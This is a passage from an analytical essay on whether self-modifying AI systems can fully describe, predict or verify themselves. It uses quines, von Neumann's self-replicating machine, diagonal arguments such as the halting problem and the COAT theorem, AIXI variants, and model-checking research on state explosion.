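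The description may be longer than it needs to be, though. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to show that no reliable procedure can certify infinitely many programs as the shortest ones for what they do. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a search program that runs the procedure until it certifies a program longer than the search program, and then behaves exactly like that longer program. The search program would do the same job with less code, so the certificate would be false. A system that tried to shrink its code as far as possible, as Yampolskiy expects the most advanced systems to do, could not in general tell when it had finished.

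### What does not fit

Yampolskiy's memory argument is much stronger when applied to a system's state than to its program text. No method can losslessly shorten every file, and for the same reason no system can always store an exact record of its whole current state and still have room for anything else.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) apply this to agents that are part of the world they reason about. To model the world in every detail, such an agent would have to model itself in every detail. They argue that this self-model would be as big as the agent and so could not fit inside it.

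There are exceptions, such as a memory that contains mostly zeros, which is easy to compress. A program that uses no randomness and receives no outside input can also describe its current state briefly, by giving its text, its starting data and the number of steps it has run. Someone with a second computer could rebuild the exact state from this description, but the program itself usually couldn't, because it would need room for the rebuilt state.

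Yampolskiy's point about disks is less convincing. When a laptop hibernates, it copies its working memory to its disk, and a program could study the copy after the laptop wakes up. The copy is a complete record of the working memory at one moment, though it doesn't describe the whole disk and is out of date as soon as work resumes. An outdated copy is often enough, since an error in yesterday's copy is probably still present today.

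A program can contain its own description without causing an infinite regress, but it causes one if it tries to run that description to the end. One of Fenner's exercises is about a program whose only instruction is to run itself. The program works out its own text and starts simulating a copy, which does the same, and so on forever.

Even a description that a system can easily store may be hard for it to use. The full description of a language model with 8 billion two-byte weights is a 16-gigabyte file, plus the fairly short program that runs the network. Any machine that runs the model already stores that file. But the model can only process as much text at once as fits in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Even if a special vocabulary had one token for each of the 65,536 possible two-byte values, the weights would take up 8 billion tokens, or 8,000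 context windows of a million tokens each.

In a standard design, the computer uses all of the model's 8 billion weights to produce each token, but the model can't look any of them up. An AI agent with access to the file could write code to search the weights, or to change some of them and test the effect, and then read only the results. Human researchers also study neural networks this way, without reading the weights from beginning to end.

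### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann dealt with a physical version of the regress in the late 1940s. Living things have offspring as complex as they are, and evolution has produced more complex organisms from simpler ones. This is puzzling because a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete plan of it, plus the equipment to carry out the plan, so one would expect it to build only things simpler than itself.

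His solution, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, was a machine with three working parts and a blueprint:

- The constructor builds any machine from a blueprint of it.
- The copier duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it.
- The controller makes the other two parts work in the right order.

The blueprint describes the controller, the copier and the constructor. The controller first has the copier duplicate the blueprint. Then the constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine so that it can reproduce too. The blueprint doesn't have to include a description of itself, because the machine copies it separately. The template in the quine works the same way.

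This design also allows machines to have descendants more complex than themselves, which von Neumann expected above his critical size. Suppose a machine has a fourth part that does some other job, and the blueprint includes it. A random change to that section of the blueprint will appear in the offspring and all their descendants, and it can spread if it is useful. By complexity, von Neumann meant "the potentiality to do things" rather than the number of parts. He didn't define it exactly or say what the critical size was.

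A machine can be very simple and still copy itself. Zhang and colleagues mention that later researchers designed self-copying loops much simpler than von Neumann's machine by giving up the ability to build arbitrary machines. The 41-character quine also copies itself, with the help of the Python interpreter. It will never get better at anything, so a full self-description isn't enough for improvement. Von Neumann's machine doesn't need to understand its blueprint either, because the copier only duplicates it and the constructor only follows it.

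### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. They start with a program that simulates itself, and they avoid the endless regress by giving it a time limit. Let $f_T$ be a procedure that simulates any given program for at most $T$ steps. By the recursion theorem, there is a program $e^*$ that does this to its own text:

$$\varphi_{e^*} \simeq \varphi_{f_T(e^*)}.$$

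Here $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes, and $\simeq$ means that two programs give the same results. Zhang and colleagues call this ability introspection, following a textbook by Nigel Cutland.

Such a program simulates only the beginning of its own run. Suppose it needs 1,000 steps to compute its own text and 10 steps to simulate each step of a program, and $T$ is 10,000. The simulated copy spends its first 1,000 steps computing its text and the remaining 9,000 simulating the first 900 steps of another copy. The regress ends there, because 900 steps aren't enough for that copy to compute its text. The original program has simulated only the first 10,000 steps of a run that takes more than 100,000. Raising $T$ doesn't help, because it makes the run longer too.

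The self-improving program adds an evaluator $V$, which scores the record of the simulation, and a modifier $M$, which uses the score to write a changed text. Applying the recursion theorem to $M \circ V \circ f_T$ gives a program that simulates itself, scores the result and outputs a successor. Running the successor produces the next version, and so on. The theorem gives the program access to its own text, but any skill at improving that text has to come from $V$ and $M$. In the basic design, the record that $V$ scores mostly shows the program simulating itself. $M$ and $V$ can simulate changed versions before accepting them, but this would be more informative if they ran those versions on useful tasks, which is much closer to ordinary software testing.

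Zhang and colleagues prove several theorems about these programs. The completeness theorem states that any such program can reach every possible program text through a finite series of self-modifications. The proof uses a modifier that goes through all texts in order of length until the program has stored the target text as data, then installs that text. Reaching a text of 1,000 binary digits this way would take about $10^{301}$ steps, so the theorem has little to do with practical improvement.

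The proof also has a gap. By the paper's definitions, a program's stored $V$ and $M$ determine exactly one successor. If $M$ always returns the text unchanged, the program never reaches any other text. The proof works only because it replaces the program's own modifier with a more convenient one. It shows that every part of a program can be changed by some possible modifier, which is a weaker claim.

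The gap also affects Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a program can't guarantee a safety rule written into its own text. They reason that some series of changes would rewrite the rule, but a program whose modifier never touches the rule will keep it. Enforcing the rule from outside may still be wise, since it can be hard to tell what a complicated modifier will do.

A theorem in the opposite direction states that a self-contained program that can make any edit to itself must have a stored description of itself and a part that expands the description into the full text. This is because a program that can make any edit can also make an empty one, which requires it to produce its whole text. The text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, so the program has to regenerate it from the description. "Self-contained" means that nothing outside the program supplies its code.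 Most software isn't self-contained, because a program can usually get its own file from the operating system. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a program needs no internal description, but they don't count its self-modification as autonomous.

They prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. They also prove that, for suitable $V$ and $M$, the design is equivalent to a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

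Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first self-improving version has this introspective structure. They expect errors to accumulate and progress to stall below this threshold, and each round of modification to bring real gains at or above it. They add that the structure alone doesn't guarantee better performance, and they have no numerical measure of where the threshold lies.

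### From the theorem to language models

Zhang and colleagues say that their construction doesn't show whether any particular language model has this ability. They nevertheless use it as a standard and judge that current models haven't been shown to meet it. I don't think the theorem supports[]

 that judgement, mainly because the meaning of "self-description" changes along the way. Kleene's theorem is about having one's full text. By the end of the paper, the requirement is a "faithful functional self-model", which represents how a system processes inputs, makes mistakes and responds to changes. The 41-character quine has its full text and no functional model at all. A system may well need a functional model to keep improving, but the recursion theorem gives no reason to think so.

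The argument about weights is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues hold that a model could describe its weights only approximately, because they are numerical rather than symbolic, and that the errors would compound from one round to the next. But a computer stores each two-byte weight as exactly sixteen binary digits, so it can copy the 16-gigabyte file a thousand times without rounding error. They are right that nobody has shown that deployed models can access and control their own weights, but this is due to how companies deploy models, and a developer could change it by giving a model the file.

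The conjecture also fits poorly with von Neumann's design. Zhang and colleagues place blind random change below von Neumann's critical size, where machines degenerate. Yet in their own account of his machine, blind changes to the blueprint lead to more complex descendants. This requires copying and selection, but the machine never simulates itself.

### The ideal agent that leaves itself out

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's well-known theoretical model of an ideal agent, has no model of itself. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of these environments can contain it. It therefore can't represent the possibility that something in the world will alter the machine it runs on. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video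 game, who can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about his own brain.

The quine trick doesn't work for AIXI, a standard model of ideal reasoning, because AIXI is uncomputable and the recursion theorem covers only computable programs. Real software is computable, so it doesn't have this particular problem, but AIXI still gives no guidance on how an ideal agent should reason about itself.

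Letting AIXI consider more powerful environments would still leave it off its own list of environments, because an agent that reasons perfectly about these has to be more powerful still. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, and a reflective oracle also answers questions about machines that consult it.

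The oracle avoids an apparent paradox by answering at random. The paradox is that a machine could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 and then do the opposite. Suppose the machine queries whether its probability of outputting 1 is above one half, outputs 0 if the answer is yes, and outputs 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the probability is exactly one half, and neither answer contradicts it.

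With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can belong to the same class as the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate the agent more closely the longer it runs. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it has no use for faster code, and they find it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

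Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) as well as its environment. It predicts its later actions and uses those predictions to plan only one step ahead. The theory assumes that the policies Self-AIXI considers include an optimal one, and reflective oracles make this assumption easy to satisfy.

Wyeth and Hutter also study a simpler repair, joint AIXI, which treats its own actions and its observations as a single sequence to predict. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can, even in an environment that only echoes each action back. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes confident of the echo. But a standard correction to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. The proven failures also depend on an adversary choosing the actions,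 and it isn't known whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

### Self-models that leave things out

Real systems have limited computing power, so the practical option is an approximate self-model. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes self-modelling agents partly so that an agent can judge how valuable more computing resources would be to it. He also wants agents to use their self-models to avoid being predictable to other agents and to keep their goals consistent with their own definitions.

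An agent doesn't need a list of every one of its weights to judge the value of more memory. A record of how well it has performed with different amounts of memory might be enough. This kind of partial self-model avoids the regress because it can include itself as a single entry or leave itself out, as a city map on the wall of the town hall can show the town hall without showing the map.

A self-model can leave out things that matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could keep a "self-card" listing its abilities and typical failures, but they warn that changes based on it might damage something the card doesn't mention. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related problem with using models at several levels of detail. The models may contradict each other, either harmlessly, because the coarser ones are only approximations, or because one of them is wrong. They don't think standard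 probability theory gives a good account of when to switch to a more detailed model.

A self-modifying program can at least compare its approximate self-model with its full text. For example, if the self-model records that the program never deletes files, the program can search its code for commands that delete them. The program can regenerate its full text automatically after every edit, but the self-model's list of abilities and failures may be out of date until the program tests itself again.

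## What a system cannot predict or decide about itself

A program can search its own code and find every command that deletes files. But no method can determine, for every program, whether any of those commands will ever run. This follows from the diagonal argument that Turing used in 1936 for the halting problem. Most later theorems about the limits of self-prediction are versions of the same argument.

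### A program that does the opposite of what it predicts

Suppose a programmer has written a function called `will_stop`. It takes the text of any program, returns True if that program will eventually stop, and returns False if it will run forever. The programmer could then write this:

```
me = own_text()
if will_stop(me):
    while True: pass
```

The first line computes the program's own text, which the recursion theorem makes possible. If `will_stop` returns True, the program enters an infinite loop. If it returns False, the program skips the loop and stops. The prediction is wrong in both cases. If `will_stop` never returns anything, the program waits forever and there is no prediction. So no version of `will_stop` can be right about every program.

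This program, which we can call Contrary, has a full description of itself, so it doesn't lack information. A better predictor wouldn't help, because Contrary would do the opposite of that prediction too. But an outsider who runs `will_stop` on Contrary's text and gets True knows that Contrary will run forever.

Most programs don't contradict predictions about themselves. A program could predict that it will print 7, then print 7, and be right every time. People do the same when they make a plan and keep to it. The argument rules out a predictor that is right about every program, but many programs can still predict their own behavior correctly.

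A general-purpose system can't rely on this, because it takes instructions from people. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to predict whether its final answer will be yes or no, and then to give the opposite answer. If the assistant follows the instructions, its prediction will be wrong.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the halting result to a huge variety of other questions, as Charlesworth (2019) notes in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

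A small change to Contrary shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. The new Contrary runs the checker on its own text. If the checker reports that Contrary will never delete a file, Contrary deletes one. Otherwise, it stops without deleting anything. The checker is wrong in both cases. The same argument applies to checking whether a program will ever leak a password or make an arithmetic mistake.

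It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a programmer can leave out the delete command or run the program on a computer that blocks deletion. A checker can also return "don't know" for the hard cases. It could then be right whenever it gives a verdict, though it would fail to approve some harmless programs. A self-modifying system may be able to tolerate that, since it can write its successors in a style that its checker can handle.

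### Predicting a decision before the deadline

Nobody waits forever for a real decision, so Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, adds a deadline to the halting problem. His deciders are programs that answer yes or no to a question, and a decider that hasn't answered after $T$ steps is counted as answering no. Every decision is then predictable in principle, because a predictor can run the decider until the deadline. But Lloyd uses a technique that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 to show that any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than $T$ steps.

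Suppose the program Contrary has an hour to answer a yes-or-no question. It uses the predictor to predict its own answer, then gives the opposite one. If the predictor finished in 50 minutes, Contrary would have ten minutes left to give the opposite answer. A predictor that is always right must therefore take nearly the whole hour or longer. If it takes two hours, Contrary is still running it at the deadline. Giving no answer counts as "no", so the predictor's output of "no" is correct but an hour late.

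Lloyd concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself". This goes further than his proof, which shows only that a method that works for every decider must be slow for some of them. A particular decider may be easy to predict, as Lloyd's own example shows. For years, he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time, felt that he might choose anything, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order because she remembered his previous lunches, so she didn't have to simulate his deliberations. A system could keep similar records about itself and predict many of its outputs with a small fraction of the computation needed to produce them.

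The theorem also measures computation in steps rather than seconds, so a copy of a system on a computer ten times as fast could do an hour's work in six minutes. Lloyd accepts that a fast enough simulation could predict a brain's decision before the brain reached it. The prediction would remain correct unless the original system saw it and reacted by doing something else.

### A question for every agent

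Gödel and others have tried to apply his incompleteness theorems to the human mind. Charlesworth objects that this works only for a perfectly consistent reasoner that uses nothing but formal rules. In a standard formal system, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, including 0 = 1. People and language models contradict themselves fairly often without going on to accept every statement.

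Charlesworth's own theorem, which he calls the COAT theorem, allows for mistakes. An agent, in his sense, is anything that turns inputs into outputs, and only its first output for a given input counts. Formally it is a function from some set of natural numbers to the natural numbers. For any agent, at least one of these statements is true:

1. No Turing machine can accurately simulate the agent's inputs and outputs.
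2. There is a specific halting question to which the agent cannot output the true answer.

If the first statement is false, a mechanical procedure can also produce a question of the second kind from any program that simulates the agent. The first statement is false for ordinary software, because the software is itself a program that produces the agent's outputs. So every AI system that runs on an ordinary computer has such a question, unless its outputs depend on physical randomness that no program can imitate.

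The procedure builds another version of Contrary, with the simulation of the agent in place of `will_stop`. The question, Q, is whether this Contrary stops or runs forever. Contrary works out its own text, writes out Q, and runs the simulation on Q. If the simulated agent outputs "it runs forever", Contrary stops. If the agent outputs anything else, or nothing, Contrary runs forever. So the agent can't answer Q correctly.

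In Q, Charlesworth makes the agent choose between two opposite statements about the same program. This is necessary because, if the agent only had to judge the statement "Contrary stops" true or false, a careless agent that answered "true" to everything would be right whenever the statement was true.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to be consistent or even competent. His examples include a person who thinks 18 + 25 = 43 is false, and a rock, which satisfies the second statement because it never outputs anything. The theorem also covers groups, so a laboratory and all its AI systems together have a question of their own, provided they get no outside help.

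Charlesworth concludes from this that nothing can fully comprehend itself. He borrows a standard from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people don't really understand something until they can express it as an algorithm. By this standard, an agent that comprehended itself would have mastered the program that simulates it, but there is always a truth about a variant of that program that the agent can't output.

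That is a very demanding standard, and the gap it reveals is narrow because Contrary reacts only to what the agent outputs for one exact wording of one question. Charlesworth points out that an agent may give opposite answers about the same machine under two different code numbers, and that it may accept the true statement when given that statement alone. Suppose a system answers Q with "it stops", which is wrong because Contrary then runs forever. The system could still answer a reworded question correctly and have a good explanation of everything else it does.

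### Does each new version get a new blind spot?

A system could store the correct answer to Q in a table and output it from then on. But it would then be a different agent with a different program, and the procedure would produce a new question for it. Version 1,000 might be able to answer the questions that versions 1 to 999 couldn't and still have a question that it can't answer.

Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, makes a similar argument about proofs in what the paper calls finite syntactic systems, which have finitely many symbols, starting terms and rules for rewriting one term as another. Buono argues that if such a system is consistent and can encode its own rules as numbers, there is a statement about its own limits that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding rules may settle that statement, but each enlarged system has an undecidable statement of its own. Buono treats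 an AI that keeps learning as a series of snapshots with fixed weights and applies the theorem to each.

For consistent formal systems with enough arithmetic, a chain of this kind follows from Gödel's work, so it doesn't depend on Buono's proof, which has a serious error. It assumes that a computer can decide whether a statement is provable because it can list all possible derivations. If a proof exists, the list will eventually include it, but if none has appeared after a billion derivations, nobody can tell whether one will appear later. This is the halting problem again. It's also unclear what the theorem means for a language model, which often contradicts itself. Buono replies that inconsistent systems are even worse off because they can derive anything. That is true in standard formal logic, but a language model that gets one sum wrong doesn't then output every false statement. Charlesworth's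 theorem deals with such systems better.

Buono's second, more unusual claim is that a finite system can understand its own limits if someone else describes them, but can't originate the idea. According to Buono, an AI that outputs "I have limitations in generalization" is repeating something that came from people.

The 41-character quine shows that a system can represent itself without an infinite regress. This counters the argument that a finite system cannot prove facts about its own limits because it would need to contain a representation of itself, which would contain another, and so on.

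The other argument is that rewriting rules act on terms and can't examine the rules themselves. Take two rules for addition, where $s(x)$ means the number after $x$:

$$0 + x \to x, \qquad s(x) + y \to s(x + y).$$

Both addition rules have a plus sign as the outermost symbol on the left, so neither can rewrite the bare term 0. Buono says that to discover this, a system would have to list its rules, take the outermost symbol from the left side of each, find that its language has other symbols, and conclude that there is a term none of its rules can rewrite. He thinks a system can't do this from the inside. But a programmer could write those steps in a few lines of Python, and a program could apply them to its own text. The two addition rules can't do this by themselves, but Buono excludes systems that weak from the theorem. The theorem requires a system that can encode its own rules as numbers,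 and such a system can do the check in arithmetic.

Charlesworth's procedure is an even clearer counterexample. The procedure is mechanical, so a system that has its own text can run it on itself and produce Q. If the system can also follow the theorem's proof, it can work out that it cannot output the true answer.

Buono could reply that whoever gave the system the procedure also gave it the idea, since he defines a system as originating a statement only if neither the statement nor equivalent information was in its input. But the procedure is general and contains nothing about this system or its question. No one has to supply the procedure, either. A program that listed every proof in standard mathematics would eventually reach the COAT theorem, though it would take an extremely long time. So finite systems can discover that they have limits, and can even find a specific one.

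Systems can also respond sensibly to this limit. Lloyd notes that a decider asked about her own decisions must sometimes either be wrong or answer "I don't know". If a system declines to answer Q, it still fails by Charlesworth's standard, but it hasn't output anything false. It can then correctly conclude, though too late to count, that Contrary will run forever, because Contrary stops only if the system's answer to Q is "it runs forever".

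### Observers inside the world they observe

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a similar result without mentioning programs. Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$. In a history $u$, $X(u)$ is how someone has set the device up, including the question it is to answer, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, which is 1 for yes or −1 for no. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be whatever the device is supposed to predict, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that in every history with $X(u) = x$,

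$$Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For each kind of weather, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert proves that for every device there is some function $\Gamma$ that it doesn't infer. In the proof, $\Gamma$ is $Y$, the device's own answer. One question the device must then answer is whether its answer will be no. A correct answer would require $Y(u) = -Y(u)$, which is impossible because $Y(u)$ is either 1 or −1.

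The result holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. It also holds if someone programs the correct answer into the device beforehand, because the correct answer depends on what the device outputs. If the correct answer is yes, the device will output no, so it can't output the answer it was given.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows that a system cannot avoid the problem by splitting into two independent parts that predict each other. The parts are independent if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose one part, Bob, has to say whether the other, Alice, is answering yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob is answering no. If Bob answers yes and is right, Alice is answering yes, so she is wrong about Bob. If Bob answers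 no and is right, Alice is answering no, so she is wrong again. Adding a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because Wolpert's first theorem applies to all three together as a single device.

Wolpert adds that these limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions rather than every possible one. He proves that for any single function, there is some device that infers it. He also rejects an older claim that a prediction can't account for the effects of learning it. Control engineers routinely use predictions that do. A car's cruise control, for instance, can forecast the car's speed while allowing for the throttle changes it will make in response.

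Physics also limits what a system can know about its present state. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or randomly. *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse* (Mayburov, 2008) states the theorem in terms of the observer's own state. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't tell them apart, and at least one such pair always exists.

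Mayburov explains that in the classical case this is because the observer has fewer independent parts than the whole. Suppose a machine has four on-off switches and three of them make up the observer. The machine has 16 possible states and the observer has only eight, so the observer cannot tell some of the machine's states apart. This limit is closer to the limits on memory than to the diagonal argument, and it applies to the state of a running system, not to its program text.

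The observer misses more when more of the machine lies outside it. With one switch outside, the machine has on average two states for each state of the observer, and with ten outside, it has 1,024. A self-modifying system that added parts without enlarging its monitor would therefore confuse more of its own states. But Breuer's theorem doesn't imply that systems must grow this way, or that the differences they miss would matter. For example, a monitor that can't distinguish a red pixel from a green one on a screen may still detect every serious fault.

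### Predicting the outline without the details

Yampolskiy's reasons for the Munchausen obstacle include computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Predicting an irreducible process requires simulating it in nearly full detail. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, contrast such processes with the orbit of a gas planet, which astronomers can calculate quite accurately from Kepler's laws without following the planet's molecules.

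Wolfram didn't give an exact definition of irreducibility. Krumm and Müller describe a later definition by Zwirn and Delahaye, in which a function is irreducible if every efficient program that computes its $n$th value must also compute essentially all the earlier values. It isn't clear how many functions satisfy this definition.

Krumm and Müller also suggest a stronger idea, which they illustrate with a cook called John. One morning John remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. A computer that scanned his brain and apartment the night before has predicted the omelette. Krumm and Müller conjecture that the computer's simulation would typically have to contain something corresponding to the memory of his wife, even if the computer had unlimited time, but they couldn't find a version of the conjecture that they could prove. It is therefore plausible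 that some AI systems are irreducible, but no known theorem implies it.

Even an irreducible process may be predictable in outline. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this in 2004 for cellular automata, Wolfram's favourite examples. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell's new colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and tracked only a summary of each block. Some automata that are irreducible cell by cell became predictable at this coarser level, including at least one that can carry out any computation.

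The automaton rule 146 illustrates how this can happen. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. Otherwise it turns white. From a random starting row, this produces an irregular pattern of triangles that looks very hard to predict. Working through the combinations shows, however, that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Long black runs therefore lose a cell at each end at every step, and no new ones form. If the longest run at the start has 101 cells, then after 50 steps there will never again be three black cells in a row. One can know this without simulating the automaton, but it gives almost no information about the colour of any particular cell.

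A usable explanation of an AI system could work the same way. The system might have no quick way to predict the exact words of its next answer but still be able to predict that the answer will be in French and won't include a password. Israeli and Goldenfeld's result doesn't guarantee that a neural network has helpful coarse descriptions, and finding them may be difficult. But it undermines the argument that a system can't understand itself because nothing predicts its exact output faster than running it.

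### The same limits at every size

Irreducibility doesn't result from great size or complexity. An automaton with an eight-entry table can be irreducible, and a planet's orbit is predictable even though the planet contains an enormous number of molecules.

The diagonal results don't depend on size either. Contrary is three lines long, not counting the predictor, and Wolpert's proof needs only a device that can answer yes or no. If complete self-analysis means being right about every question about one's own behaviour, version 1 never had that ability, so later versions can't lose it. The limit in Lloyd's theorem doesn't get relatively worse with size, since a general predictor may need as much time as the decider has, whether that is a minute or an hour.

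Growing more complex can even give a system a good deal more self-knowledge. Lloyd compares a thermostat with a phone's operating system. The thermostat has two internal states and can't represent itself at all, although a person can predict it perfectly. The operating system tracks its own memory use, and programmers could make it answer much more detailed questions about itself. But it is also complex enough for Turing's argument to apply, which makes complete self-knowledge impossible.

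To tell whether a system is getting worse at predicting itself, it would be better to test each version on ordinary questions, such as whether it will finish a job on time or which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong, than to count the questions it can't answer. Version 1 and version 1,000 both have infinitely many of those, since a programmer can make endless variants of Contrary for each. Version 1 might answer 90% of the ordinary questions correctly and version 1,000 only 50%, or the reverse, and either result would be compatible with all of these theorems.

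## Does the cost of self-understanding grow exponentially?

Yampolskiy gave no reason why self-understanding should become exponentially harder as a system grows. The best candidate is the number of possible states, which is $2^n$ for a memory of $n$ bits. Twenty bits have about a million states, and 300 bits have about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a system checked its own behaviour by going through all its states, each added bit would double the work.

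If there were no other way to prove things about a program, the exponential growth Yampolskiy describes would follow for any system that adds memory. Engineers who verify chips and software have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, so there is a good deal of evidence about when it can be avoided.

### State explosion

Their main automatic method is model checking. A tool takes a description of a system with finitely many states and a property such as "two trains are never on the same stretch of track", then searches the states for a violation. In *Model Checking*, the paper that accompanied their 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis call state explosion the method's major problem. If $n$ processes run side by side and each has $m$ states, the whole system can have $m^n$ states. A standard algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states and does little work on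 each, so the difficulty comes from how many there are.

Clarke and his co-authors add that complexity theory shows the problem is unavoidable in the worst case. *Alleviating State-space Explosion in Component-based Systems with Distributed, Parallel Reachability Analysis Algorithm* (2018) similarly finds that methods for systems built from components either take exponential time in the worst case or rely on rules of thumb.

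But a system can have a huge number of states without being a worst case. A 300-bit counter that adds one at every tick has $2 \times 10^{90}$ states and is still easy to understand. A proof that it never skips a number takes a few lines and is no harder for a 600-bit counter.

Verification tools exploit such regularities. Listing states one by one works up to about a million. In 1987 Ken McMillan realised that a tool could store a whole set of states as a formula. For example, "the first bit is 0" describes half of all states, however many there are. Researchers used this technique to verify some systems with more than $10^{20}$ states, and later refinements raised the figure above $10^{120}$. Even 50 bytes of memory (400 bits) have more than $10^{120}$ possible states.

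The technique also fails on some ordinary circuits. Clarke and colleagues report that for a circuit that multiplies two $n$-bit numbers, the formula for the middle digit of the result grows exponentially with $n$ when written in the form McMillan's method uses. Schoolchildren learn how multiplication works, so how hard something is for a particular tool is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain.

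Looking for errors often takes much less computation than proving that there are none. One tool searched a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements for a violation within a limited number of steps, and in 69 seconds it found the shortest one, which took 37 steps. If such a search finds nothing, it may still have missed an error that takes more steps to appear.

Abstraction is the approach closest to a usable explanation. A verification tool replaces the system with a simpler one that can do everything the original can, and possibly more. If the simpler system never breaks a rule, neither does the original. For example, to check that a program never deletes a file without asking, the tool might ignore the contents of files and track only which commands can follow which. If the simpler system does break the rule, the tool tests whether the original can do the same, and adds detail to the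 simpler system if it can't. The result is a small model that is correct about one question. A self-modifying system could keep many such models without having one that covers everything.

### Systems made of separate parts

In his 1962 essay on the architecture of complexity, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a general reason why complicated things can be easy to analyse. The notes on the essay in *Chapter 8* include his example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are $100^{10}$ combinations, so a burglar would need $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total.

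Simon thought most complex systems are at least partly like the faulty safe. He called them nearly decomposable, which means interactions between subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, but not negligible. People in the same department of a company, for instance, deal with each other all day and with other departments now and then.

The possible saving is very large. Suppose a system has 300 parts, each on or off. If every part can affect every other, an exhaustive check has to cover about $2 \times 10^{90}$ joint states. If the parts instead form 30 independent modules of ten, each module has 1,024 states, and checking them all takes

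$$30 \times 1{,}024 = 30{,}720$$

steps. Doubling the number of modules only doubles the work.

This calculation assumes that the modules don't interact, in which case they hardly form one system. If each module receives five on-off signals from the others, every one of its 1,024 states can occur with any of 32 combinations of signals, and the total number of cases to check rises to 983,040. With 20 signals per module, it is about 32 billion. The total still grows exponentially, but with the size of each module and its interface (the connections through which it affects and is affected by the rest), not with the number of modules. A system can therefore grow without limit and remain easy to check in this way if its modules and interfaces stay small.

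These figures cover only modules that behave correctly whatever signals they receive, and most modules don't. A module that saves files, for example, may work only if no other module changes a file halfway through. The usual solution is to prove that the module works under an assumption about the other modules, then prove that they satisfy it. Sifakis, in his part of the Turing Award paper, admits that this approach had not met expectations, partly because finding the right assumptions can take as much work as checking the whole system at once.

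There are also faults that no single module has, such as a deadlock, in which two modules each wait for the other to go first and neither ever proceeds. Sifakis expected any fully general method for combining proofs about modules to be intractable, so he recommended methods for particular kinds of fault or system. His example is D-Finder, a tool that looks for deadlocks by analysing the modules and how they depend on each other.

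Loose connections also help because the order of unrelated events usually doesn't matter. Ten events can happen in 3,628,800 different orders, but if none affects any other, a tool has to examine only one order. *Model checking* (2019) reports that this works particularly well for communication protocols and other systems with several loosely coupled components.

Would a self-modifying system stay modular? Simon expected complex systems that had evolved from simpler ones to be hierarchical, because stable subsystems make larger systems easier to build. According to an introduction to a reprint of his essay *The architecture of complexity*, some connections in real systems cut across the hierarchy, so the systems are not nested like Russian dolls. Simon hoped that these connections were less important.

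This hope is risky in software. A connection that carries one bit a year is very weak by Simon's standard, but that bit may be a command to erase everything. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a similar objection about physical systems, where small differences can have large effects and make the influences of connected subsystems hard to separate.

A system that keeps any change that raises its score has no particular reason to keep its interfaces narrow. A shortcut between two distant modules might make it faster, but after enough shortcuts the modules would no longer be separate. A system that designs its successors deliberately might avoid this because tangled code is hard to change, which is why human programmers try to avoid it. The mathematics doesn't settle which tendency is stronger in practice, so answering that would require studying real code.

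### A race between ability and need

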